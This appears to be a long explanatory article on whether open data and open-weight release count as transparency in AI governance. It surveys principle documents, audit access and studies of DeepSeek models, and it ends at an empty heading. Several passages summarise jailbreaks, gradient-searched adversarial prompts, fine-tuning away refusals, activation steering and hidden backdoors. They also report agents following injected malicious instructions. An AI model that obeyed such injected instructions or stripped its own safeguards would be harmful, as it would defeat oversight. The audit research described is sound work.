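# Whether open data and open-source release count as transparency in AI governance

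## What do transparency and openness mean in AI?

In AI governance, transparency means giving people outside a developer the information they need to understand, check or challenge an AI system or the organisation behind it. Openness means making the parts of an AI system available for others to obtain, use and change. Some governance documents list open data and open-source release as forms of transparency. Others treat open release as a matter of competition, research or security, and a few say that transparency does not require it. Whether open release counts as transparency depends first on what a developer releases when it calls a model "open", which varies a good deal, and partly on what outsiders can learn from the release.

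### The parts of a release

The debate is mostly about foundation models. These large models learn from very broad collections of text, images or other data, and people then adapt them to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on foundation models.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Beyond the Binary*, a Brussels think tank report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), explains that weights determine how the model behaves because they set how much each aspect of an input counts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and suitable software can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds.

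Training code is the software that processes the data and adjusts the weights. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that outsiders mostly cannot run published code if it relies on software libraries that exist only inside the developer's company. Training data is the material the model learns from. The Pile, a collection that the research collective EleutherAI published, is 1,346 gigabytes, which Solaiman and colleagues consider fairly manageable to store.

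Documentation is whatever the developer writes about the model. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), firms often issue a technical paper with benchmark results and, more recently, a model card, which is a short summary of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. A system card or safety report covers risks and safeguards in more detail. Documentation describes the system, whereas weights, code and data are parts of it.

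The last element is the licence, which gives away some of the rights that copyright law reserves by default to a work's creator. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes the range of licences in ordinary software. Permissive licences require little more than attribution. Copyleft licences require anyone who builds on the work to pass it on under the same terms. Source-available licences let people read the code but may forbid them to modify, redistribute or sell it. Code under a source-available licence can therefore be transparent without being open, because anyone can inspect it but may need permission to build on it.

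An AI system has more than these five parts. Nobel and colleagues count eight components, including computing hardware, human labour, operational records and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything), and argue that each can be open to a different degree. The label "open-source AI" obscures much of this variation. People still dispute whether it requires releasing the training data, and Özcan and colleagues complain that "open" often overstates how transparent a release is.

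### From internal use to full release

The now common view that openness is a matter of degree goes back to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023). Solaiman, who works at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, sorted the release methods of systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels. One level relies on an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

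| Level | What outsiders can do | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know the system exists | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Obtain the system in steps while the developer studies possible harms | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Enter inputs and see outputs on the developer's servers | Midjourney, through a chat service or website |
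| Cloud or API | Query the model from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves, but without some components, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Obtain every component, training data included | EleutherAI's GPT-J; BLOOM, the work of over 1,000 researchers |

Each step down the table gives outsiders more scope for audits and research, and leaves the developer with less control over what people do with the system. Developers do not always choose how much gets released. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Outsiders can also learn about a model when none of its components have been released. Researchers used EleutherAI's testing tools to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

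Solaiman also groups the things a developer might release by purpose, which is arguably more useful for understanding transparency than the gradient. Some give access to the model itself. Others help people analyse risk, such as records of how the developer chose its data, information about the workers who helped to adapt the model, and evaluation results. A third group, which includes training code and configuration settings, helps people rebuild the model. Most of the risk-analysis material is disclosure in the ordinary sense, and most of the rebuilding material is openness. Training data belongs to both groups, because people need it to rebuild the model and can also search it for bias.

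The six levels are coarse. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues observe in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the downloadable level covers many different packages, and that benefits and risks depend on exactly which components and documentation are released. Even the fully open level requires only basic documentation. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, lists the gradient as one way to describe openness, along with numerical scores and a simple choice between open and closed.

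Not everyone who can download what a developer has released can use or examine it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which takes money, equipment and skill. They estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware required at least $200,000 of graphics processors for a compressed version and $300,000 at the original precision, excluding servers. Renting is often easier, and smaller models need far less.

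### Where the two concepts separate

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. It notes that people sometimes use "transparency" and "openness" interchangeably, and defines transparency as "public access to information" and openness as "public access to (at least) model weights". Under these definitions, a developer can be transparent about a model without releasing its weights, or open without explaining anything about it.

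The scoring separates openness from transparency less clearly than the definitions do. A developer gains one transparency point for openly releasing its weights, another for releasing code that lets others train and run the model, and another if a third party has direct access to the training data. Openness accounts for only a few of the 100 points. Awarding them makes sense if people learn something from released weights, but then openness is partly a form of disclosure, not just a related idea.

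Two models in the same study show how much openness and transparency can differ. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an API without releasing its weights, but it published risk evaluations and tests of its safeguards when it released the model. It met seven of the ten indicators on risks and mitigations. Alibaba let anyone download the weights of Qwen 3 but met none of the ten. Neither company had submitted a report, so Wan and colleagues searched the public record for both.

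Alibaba did publish some documentation for Qwen 3. On the model's properties, such as its architecture and the other models it derives from, Alibaba met three of four indicators and Anthropic met only one. An engineer deciding how to build on Qwen 3 would find much of what they needed, but someone asking what harms Alibaba had tested for would not. Calling one of these models "more transparent" than the other therefore means little without specifying which information is disclosed and who it is useful to.

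### Transparent to whom, and for what

*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines transparency in terms of an object X, an audience A and a purpose P. X is transparent to A for P when relevant and understandable information about X is available and accessible to A, and that information is sufficient for P. The paper calls this moral transparency when the purpose is to give an account of how X supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals, such as fairness.

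Each condition can fail separately. The owner of a tool that predicts reoffending may refuse to share information about its model with a campaign group. A company may publish a fact in a footnote that no web search turns up. A technical explanation may be complete but incomprehensible to the person who asked for it, or clear but not answer their question. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know why so they can contest the decision. Releasing the model's weights would not help them do that, but it might let a researcher with the right equipment test whether the software treats some groups worse than others.

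Hayes and colleagues also argue against equating transparency with openness. They define openness as an attitude of candour and transparency as a state of affairs. Edward Snowden's leaks brought some transparency about the US National Security Agency, though the agency was not open. An organisation can also be entirely forthcoming and still overwhelm its audience with material that nobody can interpret. Because "openness" here means candour rather than the release of components, the argument applies only partly to AI models. The concern about uninterpretable material applies best. Hayes and colleagues also accept that a trustworthy auditor with enforcement powers may sometimes see material withheld from the public. On that view, a closed model can be transparent to the people who need to check it, whereas Wan and colleagues count only what is public.

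Surveys can partly show what different audiences want from AI transparency. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy, and ran a focus group with users. All three groups most wanted to know that outputs were accurate and that their personal data was safe. But while 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers said current practice met their needs very well, only 28% of users did. Only 32% of users knew of model cards or had used them, compared with 76% of builders. Users gave more weight than the other groups to citations and sources, and policymakers cared more about training-data information and independent audits. When the scenario changed from a low-stakes question to one about health, the share of users who wanted to know the limits of proper use rose from 12% to 44%.

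The samples of builders and policymakers are small, and the researchers found many of the policymakers through personal networks, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. The gap in awareness of model cards is still too large to dismiss for those reasons. Smith and colleagues list downloadable weights as a kind of transparency in their background discussion, but they did not include weights or code among the 13 features they asked people to rate, so the survey cannot show whether users or policymakers want weights. Much of what the surveyed users ask for, such as sources and confidence levels, is information that weights alone do not supply.

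### An earlier case: open government

The word "open" caused similar confusion in government. *The New Ambiguity of 'Open Government'* (Yu and Robinson, 2012) traces the phrase "open government" to the United States in the 1950s, when newspaper editors were pressing for access to federal records. The phrase then meant accountability, and the editors' campaign led to the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. Scientists and programmers separately came to use "open data" for raw information that others could process and reuse.

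The Obama administration merged transparency and openness. Its Open Government Directive told each federal agency to publish at least three "high-value" datasets online. Data could qualify because it created economic opportunity, even if it did not expose the agency to scrutiny. Many agencies posted data that was already available elsewhere. Yu and Robinson describe a similar problem in Hungary, where Budapest and Szeged published machine-readable transit timetables so that Google Maps could plan journeys, while the national government was becoming less accountable. The timetables were open government data, but they did not make the government more accountable. Beth Noveck, who had run the White House initiative, later wrote that "open government" had been "a bad choice" of name because people kept taking it to mean transparency about government.

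Yu and Robinson see value in open data. It can make existing records far easier to analyse, and a programme that begins for economic reasons may end up exposing corruption. But they object that a shared label lets governments take credit for accountability when they have delivered only technology. *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability*, a published reply, accepts this analysis and adds that even real transparency may not lead to accountability, which also depends on publicity and people's capacity for political action.

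The parallel with AI is limited because a bus timetable contains nothing about how ministers behave, whereas a model's weights are the very thing whose behaviour people want to examine. An open-weight release is therefore a better candidate for transparency than a timetable. But the weights may reveal almost nothing about the company that made the model, how it tested the model, or why it released it.

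### Three possible answers

On one view, open release is itself transparency, because a developer that publishes a system's components has shown people the system. Nobel and colleagues come close to this view when they define openness partly as the degree to which components are transparent in their operation. A more cautious view treats release as a means to transparency, which works when someone has the skill, equipment and documentation to turn weights or data into findings. Solaiman's claim that openness helps auditors fits this second view. On a third view, openness is a separate good, valuable for competition, research or control over one's own tools, and any transparency it brings is incidental.

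The choice of definition affects how a developer can comply with any rule that requires disclosure. If open release is transparency, a developer that publishes its components has done much of what the rule requires. If release is a means to transparency, the developer has complied only to the extent that outsiders can find the information the rule was meant to provide. If openness is a separate good, the developer must still provide every document the rule requires.

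## Do statements of AI principles class open data and open source as transparency?

Some statements of AI principles class open data and open source as transparency, but most do not. Since about 2016, governments, companies, universities and campaign groups have published hundreds of these statements, which are mostly voluntary. Most call for transparency, but only a minority mention open source or open data, usually as a way to share the benefits of AI or to prevent monopolies.

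### How the surveys sort open source

Several research teams have compared statements of AI principles by labelling the contents of each one and grouping the labels under broader headings. The strongest support for counting open source as transparency comes from *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 documents. They put "open source data and algorithms" under the heading "Transparency and Explainability" and found it in ten of the documents (28%). But the heading also has separate entries for transparency itself and for explainability, meaning people's ability to find out how a system reached its result. So even in this survey, open source is grouped with transparency but is not part of its definition.

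A larger meta-analysis from 2023 classes open source separately from transparency. It covers 200 policies and ethical guidelines from public bodies, academic institutions, companies and civil society organisations, and identifies 17 recurring principles. Transparency is one of these, and another combines open source with fair competition and cooperation.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 84 documents, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found transparency in 73, more than any other principle. The labels they counted as transparency include explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, but not open source. But when they describe what organisations think developers should disclose, they cite three documents that suggest source code: a position paper by a working group of the European Greens, a briefing from Britain's Institute of Business Ethics, and a Council of Europe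 charter on AI in the courts. They put access to data under justice and fairness, citing eight documents that call for it.

Three documents out of 84 is a much smaller share than Fjeld's ten out of 36, but the two teams counted different things. Fjeld's category includes open data as well as code, and covers calls for openness whatever the motive. Jobin and colleagues described proposals to disclose source code for the sake of transparency. Disclosing code also doesn't make it open source, as source-available licences show.

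A fourth survey, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), compared 21 major guidelines in a table with a single row for "transparency, openness", and marked 15 of them in that row. A mark could mean that a guideline calls for companies to explain their systems, publish their code, or both. The row therefore shows that Hagendorff considered transparency and openness close enough to combine, but not how many guidelines connect them.

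### Why the same document ends up under different headings

The surveys draw on many of the same documents, so differences between their samples explain only part of the disagreement. For *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), Gornet, Delarue and colleagues assembled 436 statements of AI ethics and compared their list with the samples used in earlier surveys. Jobin's sample includes 18 of Hagendorff's 21 documents and shares 20 documents with Fjeld's.

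IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, the academic framework *AI4People* and the policy principles of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, appear in both Hagendorff's sample and Jobin's. Jobin and colleagues cite all three in their account of transparency, which they treat as including explainability. Hagendorff gives explainability a separate row, where he marks all three, and so marks none of them for transparency.

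Reviews also differ in how they class open data. Fjeld lists the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence in the open-source category, which falls under transparency. Jobin and colleagues cite the same declaration among documents that call for fair access to data, which they class as justice.

The word "transparency" has also become too common to separate one group of authors from another. Gornet and colleagues used software to find which words tend to occur near each other in their 436 documents, and found clusters of technical, regulatory and business language. The clusters did not change when they repeated the analysis on the 257 documents that contained Jobin's transparency keywords. They conclude that people now use the term indiscriminately in all three kinds of text. When they selected documents on explainable AI instead, the vocabulary became far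 more technical, so the method can detect a term that belongs mainly to one field. The result for transparency is still weak evidence, because the 257 documents make up 59% of the collection and would tend to resemble the whole. Gornet and colleagues also acknowledge that keywords such as "disclosure" and "showing" are very general.

A summary can also overstate how well a document fits a category. A table from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, gives "openness and visibility" as one meaning of transparency, and explains it as making data, algorithms and development processes open and accessible for scrutiny. Its example is the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, which call for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and design procedures. But the department's aim in that passage is for its own "relevant personnel" to understand the technology, which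 it can achieve without showing anything to the public.

Counts like these can show how often organisations ask for open source and how researchers classified it, but not whether that classification is right. Jobin and colleagues mention a more useful argument for deciding that, which is that transparency is a "proethical" condition, one that can enable or impair ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle in its own right. This fits the view that release is a means to transparency, and that publishing code or data counts as transparency when it helps someone to hold a developer responsible, detect unfairness or contest a decision, however many organisations have endorsed the idea.

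The age of the documents also limits the surveys. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting in April 2019, and Fjeld's and Hagendorff's samples are from about the same time. Large language models with downloadable weights were not yet a policy issue, so "open source" in these documents mostly means software and datasets. A government that favoured publishing the code of a benefits calculator in 2018 was not taking a position on releasing the weights of a powerful general-purpose model.

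### The reasons the documents give

Most documents in Fjeld's open-source category do not justify openness as a way to inform or protect the people AI affects. For example, the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2019, encourage open AI platforms under the title "Open and Share" in order to avoid monopolies over data and platforms, share the benefits of AI and give different regions and industries equal opportunities to develop. They list transparency under a separate principle, "Be Ethical", with explainability, fairness and auditability, whereas Fjeld puts openness and transparency under one heading.

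The Montréal Declaration gives openness two separate roles. Its principle of equity supports shared algorithms, and the open data needed to train them, as a socially fair objective. Its principle of democratic participation states that the code of algorithms, public or private, must always be accessible to the relevant authorities and stakeholders for verification and control. The second demand is clearly about transparency in the sense used in AI governance, but it does not require publication. Giving a regulator confidential access to the code would satisfy much of it.

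What would satisfy a call for openness depends on the reason for it. If the goal is to prevent monopoly, a company can meet it by offering a model that small firms may download, adapt and sell, even if nobody can tell how the company trained or tested it. A permissive licence matters little if the goal is verification, which requires that the right people can see enough to reach a judgement. Jobin and colleagues also found the concern about monopoly, or something close to it, and class "minimizing power concentration" under beneficence, the principle of doing good.

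More recent international agreements mostly follow the Beijing pattern. UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has a principle of transparency and explainability, but it covers open data in a separate chapter on data policy. That chapter recommends open repositories for publicly funded or publicly held source code and data. It connects them with access to information and open government, which keeps some link with accountability, but only for public material.

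The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 treats open release and transparency separately. It describes open-source software, open data and open AI models as "digital public goods", which societies can direct towards their own development needs, and places them under the objective of closing digital divides between and within countries. Its commitment to transparency and human oversight of AI systems is in a different part of the text, on AI governance.

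The declaration from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 is harder to classify. One of its priorities is that AI should be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. Listing "open" and "transparent" separately suggests that the signatories did not regard them as synonyms, but the declaration defines neither. Another priority is to avoid market concentration, so a government could sign the text believing that open release makes AI more transparent, more competitive or both.

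### The OECD and Canada on source code

The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* most explicitly rejects the idea that open data and open source count as transparency. Its commentary states that transparency "does not in general extend" to disclosing source code or sharing proprietary datasets. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and its AI principles have influenced many national policies. This principle asks those who develop and operate AI to provide meaningful information, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, understand what it can and cannot do, and can challenge its results. Where feasible and useful, the information should cover the sources of the data and the factors or logic behind a result.

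According to the OECD, code and datasets may be too technically complex for disclosure to be feasible or to help anyone understand an outcome. They may also be subject to intellectual property rights, including trade secrets.

The argument from complexity is persuasive for the person the OECD mainly has in mind, who has received a decision and wants to know why. It is much less persuasive for an auditor testing the system for bias. In Hayes and colleagues' terms, the commentary draws a conclusion about transparency as a whole from one audience and one purpose. Its words "in general" leave room for exceptions, but it describes none.

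The argument from intellectual property differs because it concerns what an owner may withhold, not what outsiders would learn. A legally protected dataset can still be highly informative. The argument is therefore a reason not to demand release in the name of transparency, but it does not show that a voluntary release would fail to make a system more transparent.

Canada is an OECD member, yet the Government of Canada's *Guiding principles for the use of AI in government* (2024) includes both things that the OECD leaves out. The sixth of its twelve principles is to publish legal or ethical impact assessments, source code, training data, independent audits or other relevant documentation. Canada gives no argument for the list, but it presents source code and training data as the same type of material as audits and impact assessments, which exist so that people can judge a system. The principle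 does not address competition or economic development.

The Canadian text is still imperfect evidence that open release is transparency. It does not use the word "transparency". The first principle promotes "openness about how, why, and when AI is used", meaning candour, and in the seventh the government promises people explanations of automated decisions and a chance to contest them. The items in the sixth principle are joined by "or", so a department could publish an impact assessment, keep its code private and reasonably say that it had followed the principle. The government also makes exceptions for privacy, security and intellectual property.

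With those exceptions, Canada and the OECD are closer than they first appear, since both would usually let a company keep a proprietary dataset secret. But the OECD assumes that code and data lie outside transparency, while the Government of Canada assumes that an agency should publish relevant material unless it has a reason not to. This is partly because their principles apply to different organizations. Canada's cover the government's own use of AI, and people have a stronger claim to inspect software that a government uses to make decisions about them. The OECD's also cover private companies, whose competitors would read anything they published.

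### Checking without publishing

Some organisations want outsiders to be able to check an AI system but do not ask for its code to be public. The Council of Europe's charter on AI in the courts, one of the three documents that Jobin and colleagues cite on source code, describes several options, the most demanding of which is "complete technical transparency". It gives open-source code and documentation as an example, which makes explicit that open source can be a form of transparency. The charter acknowledges that trade secrets sometimes rule this option out, and offers plain-language explanations and certification by independent experts as alternatives.

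The T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies, proposed "algorithmic verifiability", which would require companies to disclose enough information for others to assess the effects of their algorithms independently, but not the code itself. This works well for checking whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men, because an assessor can often tell from the tool's inputs and outputs. It works less well if the company decides how much information is enough, or if the system misbehaves only in cases the assessor didn't think to test.

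*Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE, favours disclosing the algorithm itself to agencies that validate or certify AI systems. This gives a small, qualified audience much more information. It also addresses the OECD's concern about complexity, because certifiers can employ people who understand code. But the public would have to trust the certifier's competence and independence, and could not repeat the certifier's work.

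Open source provides both the ability to inspect a system and the right to reuse it. These proposals matter to the classification because they separate the two. Anyone who values open source only for inspection should be willing to consider a substitute that doesn't allow reuse. Someone who follows the Beijing principles and wants to prevent monopolies should not be willing to consider one, because giving a certifier access to a company's code doesn't help its competitors.

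### Which authors ask for it

Companies readily endorse transparency, but there is little sign that they mean open source by it. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries, of which 54 came from public bodies, 26 from companies and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which here include universities and professional associations. Two people scored each document on 25 topics, giving zero for an absent topic, one for a passing mention and two for a substantial discussion. Transparency was among the five most prominent topics overall, and companies gave it a relatively high priority.

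Companies' emphasis on transparency is relative because they covered fewer topics, on average 12 of the 25, compared with 16.6 for public bodies and 15.5 for NGOs. Transparency can therefore rank near the top of a company's list without receiving more attention than a government gives it. Schiff and colleagues suggest that companies favour issues that concern their customers and seem to have technical solutions. NGOs put more weight than companies on explainability and accountability.

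Hagendorff's table seems to contradict this, but its numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. It marks all three government documents as discussing transparency or openness, along with seven of the eight from science, but only four of the eight from industry. Two of those four are successive versions of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which Hagendorff counts as industry although IEEE is an association of engineers. The other two are from Microsoft and DeepMind. The industry documents without a mark include those of IBM and ITI, which Hagendorff credits with discussing explainability. Schiff's larger sample is the better guide to how companies rank transparency.

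Neither study shows what companies think about open source, because Schiff and colleagues do not single it out when they compare the sectors and Hagendorff's row does not separate it from transparency. Jobin's survey has little evidence, but it is more specific. None of the three documents that it cites for disclosing source code comes from a company. Among the documents that it cites on transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations are the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposes most of the technical solutions. However, one of the eight documents that it cites for fair access to data is a policy paper by the chipmaker Intel, so companies do not oppose every kind of openness.

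ITI made the clearest industry statement on source code in its 2017 principles, when it asked governments not to make companies hand over or provide access to source code or algorithms as a condition of doing business. This is partly a matter of trade policy, since a government that obtains a foreign company's code might pass it to a domestic competitor. The request concerns only compulsory disclosure, so a company can consistently support it while publishing some of its own code, as IBM, Google and Microsoft do. But it does not distinguish between a government that wants the code for a local competitor and one that wants to check how a system works. Taken literally, it would rule out even the Montréal Declaration's demand that authorities be able to inspect private code, if a government made that a condition of entering its market.

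## What can outsiders learn from released code and weights?

Outsiders can learn a lot from a model's weights about how it behaves, but much less about why it behaves that way or how its developer trained and tested it. They usually learn less from code alone, because most of what an AI system does depends on what it learned from data. Whether people who can inspect a system can also judge it depends on which parts they have and what they can do with those parts. Documents such as the Montréal Declaration, which call for authorities to be able to verify algorithms, assume that inspection is enough.

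### What weights allow that an interface does not

People who use a model through an API can send it inputs and see its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. Anyone who downloads the weights has white-box access, which means unrestricted access to the model's inner workings. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access will miss problems that white-box methods can find.

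The simplest advantage of a downloaded model is that it stays the same. A company can update or withdraw a hosted model at any time, so a researcher who repeats last year's test may be testing a different system. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that developers can't take back weights once they have released them. They treat this as a risk, but it also lets other people repeat a test on the same model and check what the developer said about it. (One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself, so it has an interest in their benefits.)

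Weights also make it easier to find inputs that cause a model to fail. A tester with only API access mostly has to guess, but one with the weights can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use it to search for failures. This is harder with text than with images because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways around the problem. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. One developer's open release can also help outsiders test another developer's closed model. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones.

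A third use of weights is to examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can test many conversations and find no pandering, but the chatbot might still pander in one they didn't test. With access to the activations, they can train a simple program to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the information it would need to pander. A successful prediction is less informative, because a model can represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers.

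Outsiders can also retrain the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying ability often remains, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo the refusal training. An evaluator can therefore remove the refusals before testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Some companies offer fine-tuning through an API, but they decide what training to allow.

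Outsiders with the weights don't need the developer's permission to test the model. Casper and colleagues say companies have strong incentives to limit auditors' access, and expect them to do so unless the law requires otherwise. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. After an open release, the company no longer decides how much access testers get, although they still need the equipment to run the model.

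Released code and weights don't give outsiders what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which is information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model. For example, if a company trained a model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, an auditor who knew this could look for the biases that group was likely to introduce. The weights might contain those biases, but they don't include a description of the raters.

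### Three studies of DeepSeek's models

The Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download its R1 model in January 2025, and several research teams soon used the weights of R1 and related models to study safety and political censorship.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models' weights and ran them on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks using other software. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on the American models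 to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task.

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation for any of this, and DeepSeek couldn't see the test questions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because three of the four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4) are closed, and their results may partly reflect safeguards that their companies run around the model. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in promoting American AI. A sceptic can download the same DeepSeek weights and run similar tests, which would be much harder if DeepSeek's models were closed too.

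A second team, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), looked for topics that models refuse to discuss. Their method, described in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, writes the beginning of the model's answer so that the model continues by naming topics it avoids. They first tried this on Tülu 3 8B, whose developer had published its safety training data, so they knew which topics to expect. The method found 31 of 36 topics within 1,000 prompts. They then applied it to a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1, and found signs of political censorship. On some topics, the model skipped its usual reasoning and gave answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

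The American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to remove its censorship. Rager and colleagues found that Perplexity's model stayed uncensored at full precision, but that a compressed version gave censored answers again. This matters because many people run compressed models to save money. The team also used its method on Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku, since some APIs let users write the start of an answer. But it could compare the full and compressed versions of Perplexity's model only because the weights were available.

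In the third study, *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found a pattern in the activations of several open-weight models that distinguished refusing from complying. The models refused more when the researchers strengthened this pattern and less when they weakened it. In models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, the researchers found a second pattern, which suppressed reasoning, and could remove the censorship by reversing it. This is better evidence about the cause of the refusals than a list of refused prompts, because the researchers changed the models' activations and saw their behaviour change.

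Together, the last two studies are good evidence that the censorship is in the weights themselves. Neither can establish who decided to put it there, or whether DeepSeek's staff trained for it deliberately or it came from the data they used. Finding that out would require documents or testimony from the company.

### Why looking inside is not enough

A model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, with no readable explanation of how the model works. Researchers have so far explained in detail only how models do some simple tasks. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that tools for interpreting activations are imperfect, and that the problem of extending thorough analysis to large models is unsolved.

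Inspection also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can hide behaviour in them that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the full model.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll, Huey and colleagues, makes the best-known argument against relying on source code. It argues that publishing the code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. If a government publishes the code for a visa lottery, applicants can see that the program picks winners at random. But they can't tell whether officials actually used that program, or whether they kept running it until a friend won. Publication isn't necessary, according to the paper, because an agency can use cryptography to commit to a rule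 in advance and later prove that it followed the rule, while keeping the rule secret.

The claim that disclosure is insufficient applies less strongly to open-weight models than to code alone. One of Kroll's reasons is that people often can't predict what a program will do by reading it, especially if it learned its rules from data. With the weights, outsiders can run the model and find out, at least for the inputs they try. But they still don't know whether an organisation really uses what it published, which is the other problem in the lottery example.

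In *Seeing without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) object more broadly that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and understand it without having the power to change it. An algorithm's effects also depend on the people who build and use it and on the institutions around it, which the code doesn't show. Ananny and Crawford favor examining the whole system rather than only its technical part.

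I think this is right about understanding, but open weights do give outsiders some power. Perplexity could retrain a copy of DeepSeek's model to remove the censorship without DeepSeek's agreement. But if a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, that person can't change the bank's decision by changing their own copy.

### When the service differs from the weights

Most people use a model through an app or website, where it may behave differently from the released weights. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, add a system prompt, or update the model without publishing the new version. Other companies can host the same open-weight model with their own settings. Outsiders who test the weights may therefore miss a problem that users encounter, or find one that the service blocks.

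*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice. But an auditor with only that access can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. An auditor who also has the weights can give the same prompts to the downloaded model and the service, repeat them enough times to allow for random variation, and compare the answers. If the downloaded model also gives a censored answer, a filter on the company's servers can't be the only cause.

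### The publication of X's recommendation code

Since 2023, the social network X, formerly Twitter, has several times published the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. The code belongs to a recommender system rather than a chatbot, but it is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn when a company publishes code and withholds most of what the system has learned.

The first release came on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk, who owned the company, said it would let anyone work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. He also promised to publish "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet" within weeks, according to DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up* (2023).

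The code revealed the main steps. As *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes them, the system collected about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and a simple model narrowed them down. A larger model then predicted how likely the user was to like each remaining post, reply to it or engage in other ways. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

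score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The company chooses these weights, unlike those a model learns in training. In 2023 a like counted for 0.5 and a reply for 13.5. If a user had a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying, the like would add 0.05 to the score and the reply 0.135. The system therefore favoured posts that provoked replies, even if likes were much more common.

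The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considered this formula the most important thing Twitter revealed. But the formula's numbers weren't in the code. Twitter adjusted them often, so it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately. The code did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Those posts didn't necessarily reach two to four times as many people, because reach also depends on how users respond, which only Twitter had the data to measure.

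Twitter withheld the trained models and the user data behind them, which Narayanan says it couldn't release without violating users' privacy. It also left out most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared people would use the code to evade detection. Without the trained models, outsiders couldn't find out why the system had recommended a particular post to a particular person.

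### What a full audit of the code found

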